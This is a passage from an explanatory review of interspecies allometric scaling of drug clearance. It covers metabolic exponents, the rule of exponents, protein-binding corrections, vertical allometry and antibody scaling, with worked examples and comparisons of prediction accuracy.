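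The evidence is thinnest for animals over 10 kg, the group that matters most to pharmacologists because it includes humans. Dodds and colleagues conclude that Heusner's data on large mammals rule out exponents of both two-thirds and three-quarters. However, they list a slope of 0.877 with a standard error of 0.088, so 0.75 is only about 1.4 standard errors below the estimate. By those figures, the data fit three-quarters reasonably well and two-thirds less well.

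In 2003, Craig White and Roger Seymour made a new case for an exponent of two-thirds. Their equation has an exponent of 0.68. *Winter Is Coming*, a study of badger metabolism that uses the equation, says it allows for body temperature, digestive state and evolutionary relatedness. Digestive state matters because cattle and other ruminants keep fermenting food long after a meal, so their "basal" metabolic rate can include energy used in digestion. Since ruminants are heavy, this makes the line steeper.

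Converted to the same units, Kleiber's equation and White and Seymour's both give about 3.7 kilocalories a day for a 20 g mammal, but for a 70 kg mammal Kleiber's gives about 1,690 and White and Seymour's about 940. A resting adult human of that weight uses about 1,600. One species isn't enough to determine the slope, and humans have unusually large brains that use a lot of energy, but Kleiber's equation would have given a better estimate for humans.

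The dispute remained unresolved. Van Savage and colleagues argued for three-quarters in 2004, and three later papers argued that neither value was right. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* cites this sequence as evidence that the search for a single exponent has been futile.

A likelier answer is that the line is curved. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope rises with body weight in two collections, of 391 and 619 species. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues reported the same upward bend in *Nature*, and found that a quadratic curve fits the logarithms better than a straight line. This would explain why researchers who studied mostly small mammals tended to find an exponent of two-thirds, while those who included more large ones found one closer to three-quarters.

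The measured slope rises with body size, but the network model predicts that it should fall. Blood pulses in large arteries but flows almost steadily in small ones, where the 79% ratio should apply. Small vessels make up a larger share of a small animal's network, so the slope should start nearer to 1 in small mammals and fall towards 0.75 in large ones.

Painter offers a different explanation, in which the body is a sum of tissues that scale differently. Some, such as muscle, grow almost in proportion to body weight, while the brain and the linings of the skin and gut grow more slowly. A sum of power laws with different exponents always bends upward on log-log axes, because the term with the highest exponent makes up a growing share of the total as weight increases. Suppose that 80% of a 1 kg animal's metabolic rate comes from a part that grows as W^(2/3) and 20% from a part that grows as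 W. The slope is then 0.69 at 20 g, 0.73 at 1 kg and 0.84 at 70 kg. Over a narrow range of weights, this curve would look like a straight line.

The exponent also varies for reasons other than curvature. Glazier, in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, points to hundreds of studies in which it varies systematically, and argues that biologists should explain this by adaptation instead of looking for one physical law. Three-quarters may still be a fair approximation for larger mammals, as *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* suggests, and those are the animals that matter most for human doses.

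### From metabolic rate to drug clearance

Even if metabolic rate followed exactly a three-quarter power of body weight, drug clearance wouldn't have to. Pharmacologists often pass quickly over the step from metabolic rate to clearance. For example, *Considerations for Intravenous Anesthesia Dose in Obese Children* goes straight from the slope for metabolic rate and its fractal explanation to the expectation that clearance will scale the same way.

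The best argument for the step is based on blood flow. Blood carries oxygen, so the heart's output has to keep up with metabolic rate, and the liver and kidneys each receive a share of that output. The textbook liver flows in the earlier monkey-to-human example imply an exponent of 0.71. If the liver removes nearly all of the drug that reaches it, clearance nearly equals liver blood flow and should scale in much the same way.

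If the liver removes only a small fraction of the drug passing through it, the liver equation reduces to fᵤ × CLᵢₙₜ. Clearance then depends on how much of the drug is unbound, how much enzyme the liver contains and how well the enzyme works on that drug, rather than on blood flow. The unbound fraction has no obvious relation to body weight. Liver weight scales across mammals with an exponent of about 0.87, so clearance would too if the enzymes in each gram of liver were equally active against the drug in every species. From mouse to human, an exponent of 0.87 predicts 2.7 times as much clearance as an exponent of 0.75 does.

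The exponent would drop back to 0.75 only if enzyme activity per gram of liver fell slowly as body size increased. This is possible, since the cells of large animals generally use less energy, but the network model does not require it of an enzyme that happens to break down a synthetic drug. The hypothetical drug in the four-species example belongs to this second group, since the monkey's clearance was less than 7% of its liver blood flow.

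We would therefore expect different drugs to have different exponents, and they do. Mallillin and colleagues put typical values for individual physiological and pharmacokinetic quantities at roughly 0.67 to 0.80, but the five cephalosporins ranged from 0.83 to 1.24. *Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling* also treats the exponent as dependent on the compound and how the body eliminates it. In *A Bodyweight-Dependent Allometric Exponent for Scaling Clearance Across the Human Life-Span*, Wang, Peeters and colleagues (2012) found that the exponent for the anaesthetic propofol changes even within one species.

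Part of the spread in exponents between drugs is noise, because each exponent comes from only a few species. In the four-species example, the standard error of the slope is 0.108. If every drug had a true exponent of exactly 0.75 and pharmacologists tested each one in a similar panel with the same scatter, about 95% of the fitted exponents would fall between 0.54 and 0.96. Someone could mistake that spread for real differences between the drugs.

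Noise is a poor explanation for the cephalosporins, though. All five exponents lie above 0.75, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. An exponent of 1.24 is also more than four standard errors from 0.75, if the scatter was similar.

Separating an exponent of 0.67 from one of 0.75 by two standard errors would take about 30 species over the same range of weights, more than any drug developer will test. Pooling many drugs gives a precise average exponent, but the next drug may not follow it.

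### A default exponent and a constant of nature

A default exponent is good enough if, for most drugs, its error is small compared with the other errors in the prediction. An exponent of 0.75 meets this standard when the starting animal is fairly large. Replacing it with 0.67 lowers a human prediction from a 10 kg dog by 14% and one from a 5 kg monkey by 19%, both small next to the fourfold disagreement between single-species estimates in the earlier example. The change is almost twofold when the starting animal is a mouse. According to *Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Pediatric Drug Development*, Kleiber had similarly noticed that the choice of exponent mattered only when the animals differed enough in size.

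The evidence falls well short of showing that 0.75 is a constant of nature, which would have to be the same for every drug the theory covers, with a specific explanation for any departure. Metabolic rate doesn't follow a single power law, and its link to clearance holds best for drugs whose elimination depends on blood flow. When there are good data on a drug, an exponent fitted to them is more trustworthy than 0.75. Data from four species usually aren't that good, which is the practical reason to fix the exponent.

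A sound derivation would still be useful because it would predict when the line should stop being straight. A fitted line describes only the animals that researchers measured and gives no reason to expect the next one to fall on it. The network model depends on measurable quantities, such as the size of capillaries and the taper of arteries, and predicts how the exponent should change if they differ. Unlike a regression line, it also made a testable prediction about curvature, which turned out to be wrong.

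A comparable derivation for neural networks would start from how training rewards a model for representing features and arrive at an exponent for feature count. Researchers could check the derivation's assumptions directly in a large model, even if they had fitted the line only to small models.

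## How accurate are the predictions, and do the corrections help?

Pharmacologists can test allometry by comparing predicted and observed clearance for drugs that people have already taken. They usually accept a prediction between half and twice the observed value. Overestimating clearance is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to doses that are too high.

### Predicted and observed clearance

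A 2006 analysis in the Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences used 138 compounds to compare how well allometry predicts clearance for different kinds of drugs. Predictions were better for the 10 proteins than for 102 other compounds, and better for 33 drugs excreted in urine or bile than for 57 that the body metabolises. Among drugs that the liver eliminates, predictions were best for those with high clearance and worst for those with low clearance. Every error above 1,000%, meaning a prediction more than 11 times the observed value, involved a drug with very low clearance.

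We would expect this pattern if blood flow scales more regularly than enzymes do. Clearance that is already close to liver blood flow also leaves little room for overprediction.

Two years earlier, researchers had compared several methods on 103 drugs with intravenous data in rats, dogs, monkeys and humans. They classed each drug's human clearance as low, moderate or high relative to liver blood flow, and the methods put between 62% and 72% of the drugs in the right class. Scaling monkey clearance by liver blood flow did best overall. But guessing "low" every time would have scored about 70%, because about that share of the drugs had low clearance in humans. The ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores, since it held up when the researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of drugs in each class.

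A team at GlaxoSmithKline then tested 21 more drugs, most of them larger or more fat-soluble molecules of the kind companies now tend to develop. About half of the predictions from the better methods were within twofold of the actual value. Simple allometry, with no correction, was among the least accurate methods.

*PhRMA CPCDC initiative on predictive models of human pharmacokinetics, part 3* (Ring, Chien and colleagues, 2011), an industry-wide comparison, looks more encouraging. Drug companies contributed blinded data on 108 compounds, but only 19 had intravenous data in humans. The team tried 29 methods on these 19, and the best scores were 78% of predictions within twofold, 94% within threefold and 100% within tenfold. Methods based on animal data did slightly better than those based on laboratory measurements.

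The 78% is probably too optimistic as a forecast for the next drug, because it is the highest score among many methods tried on few drugs. If all 29 methods had a true success rate of 60% and made independent errors, the best of them would still predict at least 15 of the 19 drugs within twofold almost nine times out of ten. The real methods share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but some is still likely.

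*Comprehensive Assessment of Human Pharmacokinetic Prediction* (Lombardo, Waters and colleagues, 2013) compared 37 methods on a much larger set of about 400 compounds. Methods that use monkey clearance again did well.

Scaling also worked well for proteins in a later test. Mahmood (2021), in *Interspecies Scaling of Antibody–Drug Conjugates (ADC) for the Prediction of Human Clearance*, used data from mice, rats and monkeys to predict human clearance for seven antibodies with drugs attached to them. He predicted clearance of the total antibody for all seven and of the intact conjugate for three, ten predictions in all.

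| Test | Method | Within twofold |
|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline, 21 drugs | Liver blood flow, from rat | 11 (52%) |
| GlaxoSmithKline, 21 drugs | Liver blood flow, from monkey | 10 (48%) |
| GlaxoSmithKline, 21 drugs | Allometry from rat, dog and monkey, with corrections | 10 (48%) |
| Ring and colleagues, 19 drugs | Best of 29 methods | 78% |
| Mahmood, 10 predictions for 7 conjugates | Simple allometry from mouse, rat and monkey | 9 (90%) |

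These scores give a more realistic margin of error than a single regression does. The scores that Ring and colleagues report fit a bell-shaped spread of errors on the log scale, with a typical error of about 1.8-fold, so a 95% interval would extend about threefold in each direction. If only 60% of predictions were within twofold, the interval would extend about fivefold, or from 22 to 550 mL/min for the hypothetical drug with a predicted clearance of 110 mL/min. This is much narrower than the interval of 6 to 1,970 mL/min from four animals alone, because it also uses results from other drugs. It is still too narrow for drugs with very low clearance, where the 2006 analysis found errors of more than tenfold.

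All these tests also leave out drugs that never reached human trials. Companies may have dropped some of those drugs because their clearance in animals looked odd. Mahmood's earlier review, *Allometric Issues in Drug Development* (1999), urges researchers to publish failed predictions, which he says are numerous.

### Machine-learning predictors

Some newer methods use machine learning to predict human clearance from a drug's chemical structure, laboratory measurements, or both. *A Review of CYP-Mediated Drug Interactions* (2024) describes a comparison of such models on 16 Pfizer compounds with clinical data. According to *Multi-task gradient boosting with multi-modal molecular representations* (2026), a model by Keefer and colleagues that also uses laboratory data had an average error of 2.5-fold across 645 drugs.

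An average error of 2.5-fold is hard to compare with the share of predictions within twofold. If it is a geometric average and the errors are bell-shaped on the log scale, about 45% of the predictions would be within twofold. *PKSmart* (2025), which presents an open-source predictor of human pharmacokinetics, cites an average error below twofold for simple allometry, which on the same assumptions would put at least 57% of predictions within twofold. These figures come from different drugs, so they don't show that allometry is more accurate. A model that needs no animal data could still be useful with somewhat larger errors, because chemists can use it before any animal testing.

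Published summaries of the older tests also sometimes disagree. The 2026 paper reports that only 50–60% of predictions in Ring and colleagues' study were within twofold, but Ring and colleagues report 78% for their best method. The lower figure may describe a more typical method.

### Which species, and how many?

Adding an unrepresentative species can make a prediction worse, even though more species should make the fitted line more reliable. In the comparison of 103 drugs, the researchers examined the effect of adding a third species to data from two. Adding the monkey to the rat and dog improved the classification of 30 drugs and worsened that of 15. Adding the dog to the rat and monkey improved 16 and worsened 21, mostly by making the predicted clearance too high.

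However, rat–dog allometry, one of the less accurate methods in the 103-drug comparison, was one of the two best in the study by Ring and colleagues. Many of the companies had supplied data from only rats and dogs, so the team couldn't properly evaluate some of the alternatives. With only 19 drugs, chance could also explain much of the disagreement.

Two-species scaling performed poorly for the conjugates Mahmood studied. The share of predictions within twofold of the observed human clearance was 70% from mouse and monkey, 57% from rat and monkey, and 43% from mouse and rat. The mouse–rat line predicted almost 12 times the observed clearance for polatuzumab vedotin and about a twelfth of it for brentuximab vedotin.

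Two rodents do so badly because their weights are much closer to each other than to a human's. A 250 g rat weighs 12.5 times as much as a 20 g mouse, but a human weighs 280 times as much as the rat. On a log scale, a line through the two rodents therefore has to extend past the rat by more than twice the distance between them. If the rat's clearance is 1.5 times too high, the human estimate will be about 3.7 times too high. With a 3.5 kg monkey in place of the rat, the same error would make the human estimate only 1.9 times too high.

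Scaling from one species avoids this problem by fixing the relation in advance. In *Interspecies prediction of human drug clearance based on scaling data*, Tang, Hussain and colleagues estimated the relation from 102 drugs. They found that human clearance per kilogram was 0.152 times the rat's, 0.410 times the dog's and 0.407 times the monkey's. For a 250 g rat, 0.152 corresponds to an exponent of 0.67.

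These ratios also help explain why the monkey did so well in the comparisons that used liver blood flow. At the values used in the 103-drug study, human liver blood flow per kilogram is 0.25 times the rat's, 0.70 times the dog's and 0.47 times the monkey's. Compared with Tang and colleagues' formula, scaling by flow therefore gives estimates about 1.6 times as high from rat data and 1.7 times as high from dog data, but only 1.15 times as high from monkey data. Part of the monkey's advantage may be that its blood-flow ratio is about right, and a constant correction could improve predictions from the rat and dog in the same way.

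Both kinds of formula remain in use. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* (2025), a review for medicinal chemists, gives the 0.152 ratio as a quick estimate and also describes scaling from the rat with an exponent of 0.75. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 for a 250 g rat.

### The rule of exponents

The best-known attempt to improve simple allometry is the rule of exponents, which Iftekhar Mahmood and John Balian proposed in 1996. They had noticed that simple allometry tended to overpredict human clearance when the fitted exponent was high. They tried two corrections, one based on brain weight and one on maximum life-span potential, roughly the longest a member of the species can live. The pharmacologist Harold Boxenbaum had proposed both in 1982, because liver enzymes in long-lived species often break down drugs more slowly.

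To apply either correction, researchers multiply each animal's clearance by its life-span or brain weight, fit a line to the products against body weight, and extend it to 70 kg. Dividing the result by the human life-span or brain weight gives the corrected clearance. The exponent from simple allometry decides which method to use:

- From 0.55 to 0.70, use simple allometry.
- From 0.71 to 1.0, correct by life-span.
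- Above 1.0, correct by brain weight.

In his 1999 review, Mahmood adds that predictions may be much too low if the exponent is below 0.55, and unreliable if it is above 1.3, even with the brain-weight correction. He also warns against applying the rule rigidly to borderline exponents such as 0.69 and 0.71.

For example, DSTP3086S, one of the conjugates in Mahmood's 2021 study, has a clearance of 0.20 mL a day in the mouse, 2.37 in the rat and 46.9 in the monkey.

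1. Simple allometry gives an exponent of 1.06 and a human clearance of 1,052 mL a day. The observed value is 574, so the prediction is 1.83 times too high.
2. The exponent is above 1.0, so the rule calls for brain weight. The three brains weigh 0.36, 1.8 and 63 g, and multiplying by them gives products of 0.072, 4.27 and 2,955.
3. The line through these products has an exponent of 2.06 and reaches about 993,000 at 70 kg.
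4. Dividing by the human brain weight of 1,400 g gives 709 mL a day, about 1.2 times the observed value.

### What the corrections do

In 2005 Huadong Tang and Michael Mayersohn showed that the brain-weight and life-span corrections each just multiply the simple prediction by a constant that doesn't depend on the drug. This is because the log of clearance times brain weight is the sum of the two logs, so the line fitted to the products is the sum of two lines, one for clearance and one for brain weight.

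In the example, a line through the three animals' brain weights predicts a brain of about 942 g for a 70 kg animal. The human brain weighs 1,400 g, so the constant is 942 / 1,400, or 0.67. Correcting by brain weight with this panel therefore lowers the predicted human clearance of every drug by the same 33%, whatever its clearance in the animals.

The corrected prediction depends on which species are studied, because the correction constant does. Tang and Mayersohn calculated a life-span constant of 0.62 for mouse, rat and monkey, but about 0.33 for mouse, rat and dog. For brain weight, the constants were 0.47 with the monkey and 0.17 with the dog. Monkeys have larger brains for their weight than dogs do, so a line that includes a monkey comes closer to the human brain and the correction is smaller. Two teams could study the same drug, one that lies exactly on an allometric line, and get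 predictions that differ two- or threefold because they chose different animals.

The constants also depend on the brain weights, body weights and life-spans used to calculate them, so different reference values can change which correction is stronger for the same species. Tang and Mayersohn found that the brain-weight correction was stronger for every panel they examined. With the values in Mahmood's 2021 study, the brain-weight constant for mouse, rat and monkey is 0.67 and the life-span constant is 0.47, so the life-span correction is stronger.

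Changing the panel of species can also move a drug into another band. For brentuximab vedotin, the exponent is 0.59 from mouse and rat, 0.89 from mouse and monkey, and 1.18 from rat and monkey, each in a different band. Mahmood says the rule needs at least three species, and all three together give 0.90. But even three species don't determine the exponent precisely. If a drug had a true exponent of 0.75 and its data were as scattered as those in the earlier four-species example, the fitted exponent would be 0.70 or lower about a third of the time. With mouse, rat and dog, an exponent of 0.71 instead of 0.70 would cut the predicted clearance by two-thirds.

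Mallillin and colleagues call theophylline, an asthma drug, the textbook case of an exponent between 0.55 and 0.70, the range in which no correction is necessary. But Mahmood's 1999 review uses theophylline as one of its two examples to show that the exponent depends on the species used.

The tendency that Mahmood and Balian noticed may be real even if brains and life-spans have little to do with it. A fitted exponent can be too high by chance, and for a panel like Mahmood's, an exponent that is 0.1 too high inflates the human prediction by a factor of about 1.75. High exponents would therefore tend to accompany overprediction even if the errors were random, and multiplying those predictions by any constant below 1 would help on average.

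Some critics would drop the corrections and use a fixed exponent of 0.75 for every drug. Mahmood objects that this would produce serious errors for some drugs, because the exponents in his and Balian's data ranged from 0.35 to 1.39, with a mean of 0.78. The objection is fair for drugs whose true exponents are far from 0.75, but part of the spread is noise, and fixing the exponent keeps that noise out of the predictions.

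### Does the rule work on new drugs?

The main defence of the rule is that it came from real cases and has since improved predictions in many others. Even Tang and Mayersohn thought it could stay an option, since no other method had clearly proved better. Its defenders also complain that critics have tested it unfairly. Mahmood's 1999 review cites comparisons that applied a single method to every drug, although the rule is meant for choosing among methods. He reanalysed one of these comparisons, which covered 10 drugs, and concluded that the life-span correction would have done as well as the laboratory data favoured in the original study.

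But Mahmood and Balian chose the bands after seeing which correction worked for which drugs. A rule chosen this way will tend to fit those drugs, partly by fitting their noise, so the useful evidence comes from other drugs.

That evidence is mixed. Nagilla and Ward found no advantage for the rule in the set of 103 drugs. The median exponent in that set was 0.63 for drugs that allometry classified correctly and 0.80 for those it misclassified. The exponents of the two groups overlapped too much to identify the failures in advance.

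The GlaxoSmithKline test was more favourable. The rule required correcting the predictions for 11 of the 21 drugs, and the correction improved 10 of them. The exception was the cancer drug vinorelbine, whose prediction was within twofold under simple allometry but not after correction. These results are good evidence that lowering high predictions helps, but much weaker evidence for basing the reduction on brain weight or life-span. The animal data in this set generally overpredicted human clearance, so a flat reduction might have worked as well.

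A later amendment to the rule made a large difference for Mahmood's conjugates. Six of the ten predictions had exponents between 0.71 and 1.0, the range where the original rule applies the life-span correction. That correction would have left four of the six more than twofold too low, while simple allometry got all six within twofold. Mahmood had already dropped the correction for proteins because of similar failures in earlier studies. With the amended rule, all ten predictions were within twofold, compared with nine for simple allometry and six for the original rule. This was a successful but small test of the amendment on drugs that hadn't prompted it. The brain-weight correction, which the amended rule keeps, improved three of the other four predictions but worsened the one for polatuzumab vedotin, from 78% of the observed value to 53%.

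The same study includes a correction that has not yet been tested in this way. Scaling from the mouse alone with an exponent of 1.0 gave predictions within twofold of the observed value for six of ten conjugates, but several predictions were too low. An exponent of 1.1 made some too high, so Mahmood averaged the results from 0.85, 1.0 and 1.1, which brought eight of the ten within twofold. Averaging raised every prediction by less than a fifth, but this was enough to move two of them from just below half the observed value to just above it. Mahmood himself says that the method needs more data.

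A fair test of any of these corrections would fix the species, the bands and the reference values before anyone looked at the human results. It would also compare the correction with simple allometry multiplied by one constant for all drugs, because measuring brains or life-spans is only useful if it makes the predictions more accurate than a flat reduction does.

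## Which drugs break the law, and why?

Allometry works best when the body removes a drug by a process that mammals share. All mammals filter blood through their kidneys in much the same way, and Mallillin and colleagues report that drugs removed mainly by filtration, such as the antibiotic gentamicin, tend to scale well. Most of the large errors involve drugs whose removal depends on a particular enzyme, transporter or blood protein, which may affect the same drug very differently across species.

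### Enzymes that differ between species

The painkiller antipyrine is an unusually clear example. Blood proteins bind hardly any of it, and the liver removes only a small fraction of what passes through, so its clearance depends almost entirely on enzymes. In the animals studied, its intrinsic clearance was proportional to liver weight, but in humans it was only about a seventh of what that relationship predicts. A typical adult clears antipyrine at about 45 mL/min. With seven times the intrinsic clearance, the liver equation gives about 265 mL/min.

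Benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) and the epilepsy drug phenytoin showed a similar pattern. This suggests that human livers break down some drugs more slowly per gram than animal livers do, which would help explain why simple allometry so often overpredicts human clearance.

Sometimes the exception is one of the animals. *Species Differences in Metabolism of Soluble Epoxide Hydrolase Inhibitor, EC1728* compares clearance of an experimental drug in mice, cats, dogs and horses. Mice, cats and horses fell close to a line, with an R² of 0.99, even though cats cleared the drug so quickly that they seemed to be the unusual species. Including dogs, which cleared it slowly, lowered R² to 0.51. Three species can lie close to a line by luck, so this is only modest evidence that dogs are the exception. The data also don't show whether humans would resemble cats or dogs.

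Some differences between species are known in advance. Dogs, for example, lack N-acetyltransferase 2, an enzyme that humans use to break down several drugs. Mallillin and colleagues recommend that, before fitting the line, researchers check whether each species has the relevant human enzymes, transporters and drug target, and leave out those that don't. Researchers who drop a species only after seeing that it spoils the fit may be discarding the one that most resembles humans.

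The same review calls benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug withdrawn in 1982, a textbook failure of scaling by body weight. Its half-life was under 10 hours in rats and dogs but 20 to 30 hours in healthy young adults. Allometry did better than that comparison suggests, because half-life should grow roughly as W^0.25. A half-life of 5 hours in a 250 g rat would predict about 20 hours in a 70 kg person, while the same half-life in a 10 kg dog would predict only 8. In elderly patients, who were overrepresented among the deaths, the half-life could exceed 100 hours. Their kidneys worked less well, and no formula based on weight alone would have predicted that.

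### Transporters

The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and the lung-pressure drug bosentan rely on transporters, proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes, to enter liver cells. This uptake limits how fast the liver can remove either drug. People with a less active version of the gene for one of these transporters have much higher concentrations of rosuvastatin in their blood than other people of the same weight who take the same dose. If one protein can have such a large effect within a species, differences between species can easily make a drug deviate from a line fitted to body weight.

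Kidneys filter drugs into the urine and also secrete them using transporters. Healthy adult kidneys filter about 120 mL of plasma per minute, but they clear the diabetes drug metformin at roughly 500 mL/min because they also secrete it. If a species filtered metformin without secreting it, scaling from that species would predict a human clearance about four times too low.

Mahmood found that allometry tended to underpredict human clearance for ten drugs that the kidneys secrete. He proposed adjusting the kidney clearance of animals that secrete the drug, using their filtration rate, kidney blood flow and kidney weight. The adjustment improved predictions of kidney clearance for those drugs, but he said it needed more validation, and it didn't solve the problem of predicting total clearance. Even so, a systematic review of 20 drugs excreted by the kidneys found that simple allometry generally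 predicted kidney clearance well from animals other than rats.

### Saturable elimination

A power law assigns one clearance to each body weight, but some drugs have a clearance that depends on their concentration. Phenytoin is the standard example. The enzymes that break it down approach their maximum speed at ordinary doses, so

clearance = Vₘₐₓ / (Kₘ + C),

where C is the concentration, Vₘₐₓ is the fastest rate at which the enzymes can remove the drug, and Kₘ is the concentration at which they work at half that rate. Typical adult values for phenytoin are about 500 mg a day for Vₘₐₓ and 4 mg per litre for Kₘ.

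| Daily dose (mg) | Steady concentration (mg/L) | Clearance (L/day) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 50 |
| 400 | 16 | 25 |
| 450 | 36 | 12.5 |

If clearance stayed at 50 litres a day, the 400 mg dose would produce a concentration of 8 mg per litre, half the true value. Doctors usually aim for 10 to 20 mg per litre, so another 50 mg a day takes the patient from the middle of the target range to well above it.

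Saturation can also distort a line fitted to animal data. If the small species reach higher concentrations than the large ones, their clearance will look too low, which makes the line too steep and the human prediction too high. Comparing all the species at the same concentration would fix this only if they also had the same Kₘ.

### Protein binding and vertical allometry

The largest errors are called vertical allometry, because on a log-log plot the human value lies far below a line that fits the animals well. In a study of diazepam, rats cleared 81.6 mL/min per kilogram and humans 0.35. At those rates, a 250 g rat clears about 20 mL/min in total and a 70 kg person about 25, even though the person weighs 280 times as much. Clearance closely tracked surface area across rats, guinea pigs, rabbits and dogs, so nothing in the animal data suggested that human clearance would be so low.

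The cancer drug UCN-01 is an even more extreme case. Tang and Mayersohn (2006), in *On the observed large interspecies overprediction of human clearance*, found that simple allometry overpredicted its clearance about 5,000-fold, and that the rule of exponents still overpredicted it 1,750-fold.

Differences between species in protein binding are the usual explanation. If the liver removes a drug slowly, the drug's clearance is roughly proportional to its unbound fraction. If proteins bind 92% of a drug in rats and 99% in humans, the unbound fraction is eight times smaller in humans, and clearance should be about eight times lower than scaling from the rat suggests.

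The obvious correction is to divide each animal's clearance by its unbound fraction, extend a line through the results to 70 kg, and multiply by the unbound fraction in humans. For the prostate drug tamsulosin, this predicts an unbound clearance of 10,218 mL/min. The human unbound fraction is 0.01, so the predicted total clearance is 102 mL/min. Mahmood's 1999 review compares predictions for five drugs with and without the correction.

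| Drug | Simple allometry (mL/min) | Corrected for binding (mL/min) | Observed clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamsulosin | 814 | 102 | 48 |
| GV150526 | 320 | 5 | 5–7 |
| Diazepam | 861 | 817 | 26 |
| Cyclosporin | 716 | 611 | 273 |
| Quinidine | 1,452 | 2,423 | 330 |

The correction greatly improves the predictions for tamsulosin and the experimental stroke drug GV150526, hardly changes those for diazepam and cyclosporin, and makes the one for quinidine worse. The results vary because the correction helps only when human binding departs from the trend in the animals. Like the correction for brain weight, it multiplies the simple prediction by a ratio, in this case the unbound fraction in humans divided by the value at 70 kg on a line fitted to the animals' unbound fractions. The ratio is about one-eighth for tamsulosin and 0.95 for diazepam.

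The diazepam study measured unbound fractions of 13.7% in rats, 4.0% in dogs and 3.2% in humans. Dogs bind the drug almost as strongly as humans do, yet their clearance falls on the animal line, at roughly 240 mL/min for a 10 kg dog. That is more than nine times the clearance of a 70 kg person, so binding can't be the main reason that humans differ from dogs. The researchers suspected that animal livers metabolise diazepam much faster. They also thought that other organs help clear the drug in some species, because the animals' clearance exceeded their liver blood flow.

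Tang and Mayersohn suggested two warning signs that could predict vertical allometry before a human trial. One is an unbound fraction more than five times higher in rats than in humans. The other is a calculated log P above 2, which means that the drug is over 100 times more concentrated in an oily solvent than in water when the two are in contact. They also considered elimination by metabolism a reason for concern. They derived these signs retrospectively, from drugs with known outcomes. A great many modern drugs have a log P above 2, so the second sign alone would raise many false alarms.

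Tang and Mayersohn also fitted a formula to 61 sets of clearance data:

human clearance = 33.35 mL/min × (a / Rfᵤ)^0.770

Here a is the coefficient of the animals' allometric law, which is the clearance in mL/min at a weight of 1 kg. Rfᵤ is the unbound fraction in rats divided by the unbound fraction in humans. The formula doesn't use the fitted exponent. This is sensible because 1 kg usually lies inside the animals' weight range, where the fitted line is much more certain than at 70 kg.

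For diazepam, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A 250 g rat clears 20.4 mL/min. If clearance grows as W^0.67, like surface area, a is about 52.
2. Rfᵤ is 13.7 / 3.2, or about 4.3.
3. Dividing 52 by 4.3 gives 12.1, and 12.1^0.770 is about 6.8.
4. Multiplying by 33.35 gives a human clearance of about 230 mL/min.

This is still nine times the observed 26 mL/min, though much better than the roughly 900 mL/min that the same line gives at 70 kg. Binding accounts for only part of the improvement. Even with Rfᵤ set to 1, which removes the effect of binding, the formula would give about 700 mL/min. The formula lowers high predictions for any drug because the power of 0.770 makes human clearance grow more slowly than a.

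Diazepam's ratio of 4.3 is also below the threshold of 5, so the first warning sign would not have flagged one of the best-known cases. If the human unbound fraction were 2.7% instead of 3.2%, the ratio would be just over 5. Small errors in measuring such a small fraction can therefore move the ratio across the threshold.

The formula predicted human clearance better than simple allometry or the rule of exponents did, but Tang and Mayersohn had fitted it to the drugs in that comparison. The antidepressant reboxetine was a fairer test. Simple allometry predicted about 15 times its observed clearance, and the rule of exponents about 9 times. From this pattern, Tang and Mayersohn guessed that Rfᵤ would be above 5. A reviewer then supplied data showing that it was 8.5, and with that value the formula predicted about twice the observed clearance. For UCN-01, the formula did about 20 times better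 than the rule of exponents, but its prediction was still nearly 90 times too high. Tang and Mayersohn expect a more accurate measurement of the unbound fraction in humans to improve the prediction.

Researchers still disagree about whether to correct for binding. One difficulty is that the unbound fraction is sometimes higher in humans than in animals. *Application of the Population Pharmacokinetics Model-Based Approach* lists an unbound fraction of 1.3% in rats and about 6.5% in humans for the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, so the formula would raise its predicted clearance about 3.5-fold. The scaling in that study didn't account for binding. Mahmood concluded that researchers can't tell in advance whether the correction will help a particular drug, and he cites a comparison in which it lowered the average error only from 1.91-fold to 1.79-fold.

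Developers can hedge by predicting clearance with several methods. *Results from a first-in-human study of dersimelagon* describes five allometric predictions of clearance for the drug, which activates a receptor involved in skin pigmentation. The methods include simple allometry, the rule of exponents, scaling of unbound clearance, and a method that corrects the coefficient *a* for binding.

### Why antibodies scale differently

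Antibodies are too large for the kidneys to filter, and the liver enzymes that break down ordinary drugs don't act on them. Instead, cells throughout the body take them in with the surrounding fluid and digest them. A receptor inside these cells, called FcRn, binds many of the antibodies before they are digested and returns them to the blood, so they can last for weeks. These processes are similar enough across mammals that clearance in monkeys is usually a good guide to clearance in humans.

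Blood flow doesn't limit this kind of elimination, so the best argument for an exponent of 0.75 doesn't apply. The human liver receives about 2,100 litres of blood a day, whereas the observed human clearance of DSTP3086S, the conjugate in the earlier example, is 0.57 litres a day. The exponent would be about 1 if every gram of tissue digested antibodies equally fast, and about 0.75 if digestion per gram slowed with body size as much as metabolism per gram does. The usual values of 0.8 to 0.9 would make sense if digestion slows somewhat less than metabolism, though this is only a plausible interpretation.

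The data don't determine the exponent very precisely. Two groups cited in Mahmood's 2021 study found that 0.79 and 0.85 worked best for scaling antibody clearance from monkeys. Scaling from a 3.5 kg monkey to a 70 kg human multiplies clearance by 10.7 with the first exponent and 12.8 with the second, a difference of only 20%. For the antibody–drug conjugates that Mahmood studied, exponents of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.0 each put eight of ten predictions within twofold of the observed value, while 0.75 did worst, with four predictions that were too low.

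An antibody can also leave the blood by binding to its own target. If the target is a receptor on a cell, the cell may pull in the receptor with the antibody attached and digest both. Pharmacologists call this target-mediated drug disposition. A simple model adds a saturable term to the ordinary clearance:

clearance = CL_linear + Vₘₐₓ / (Kₘ + C)

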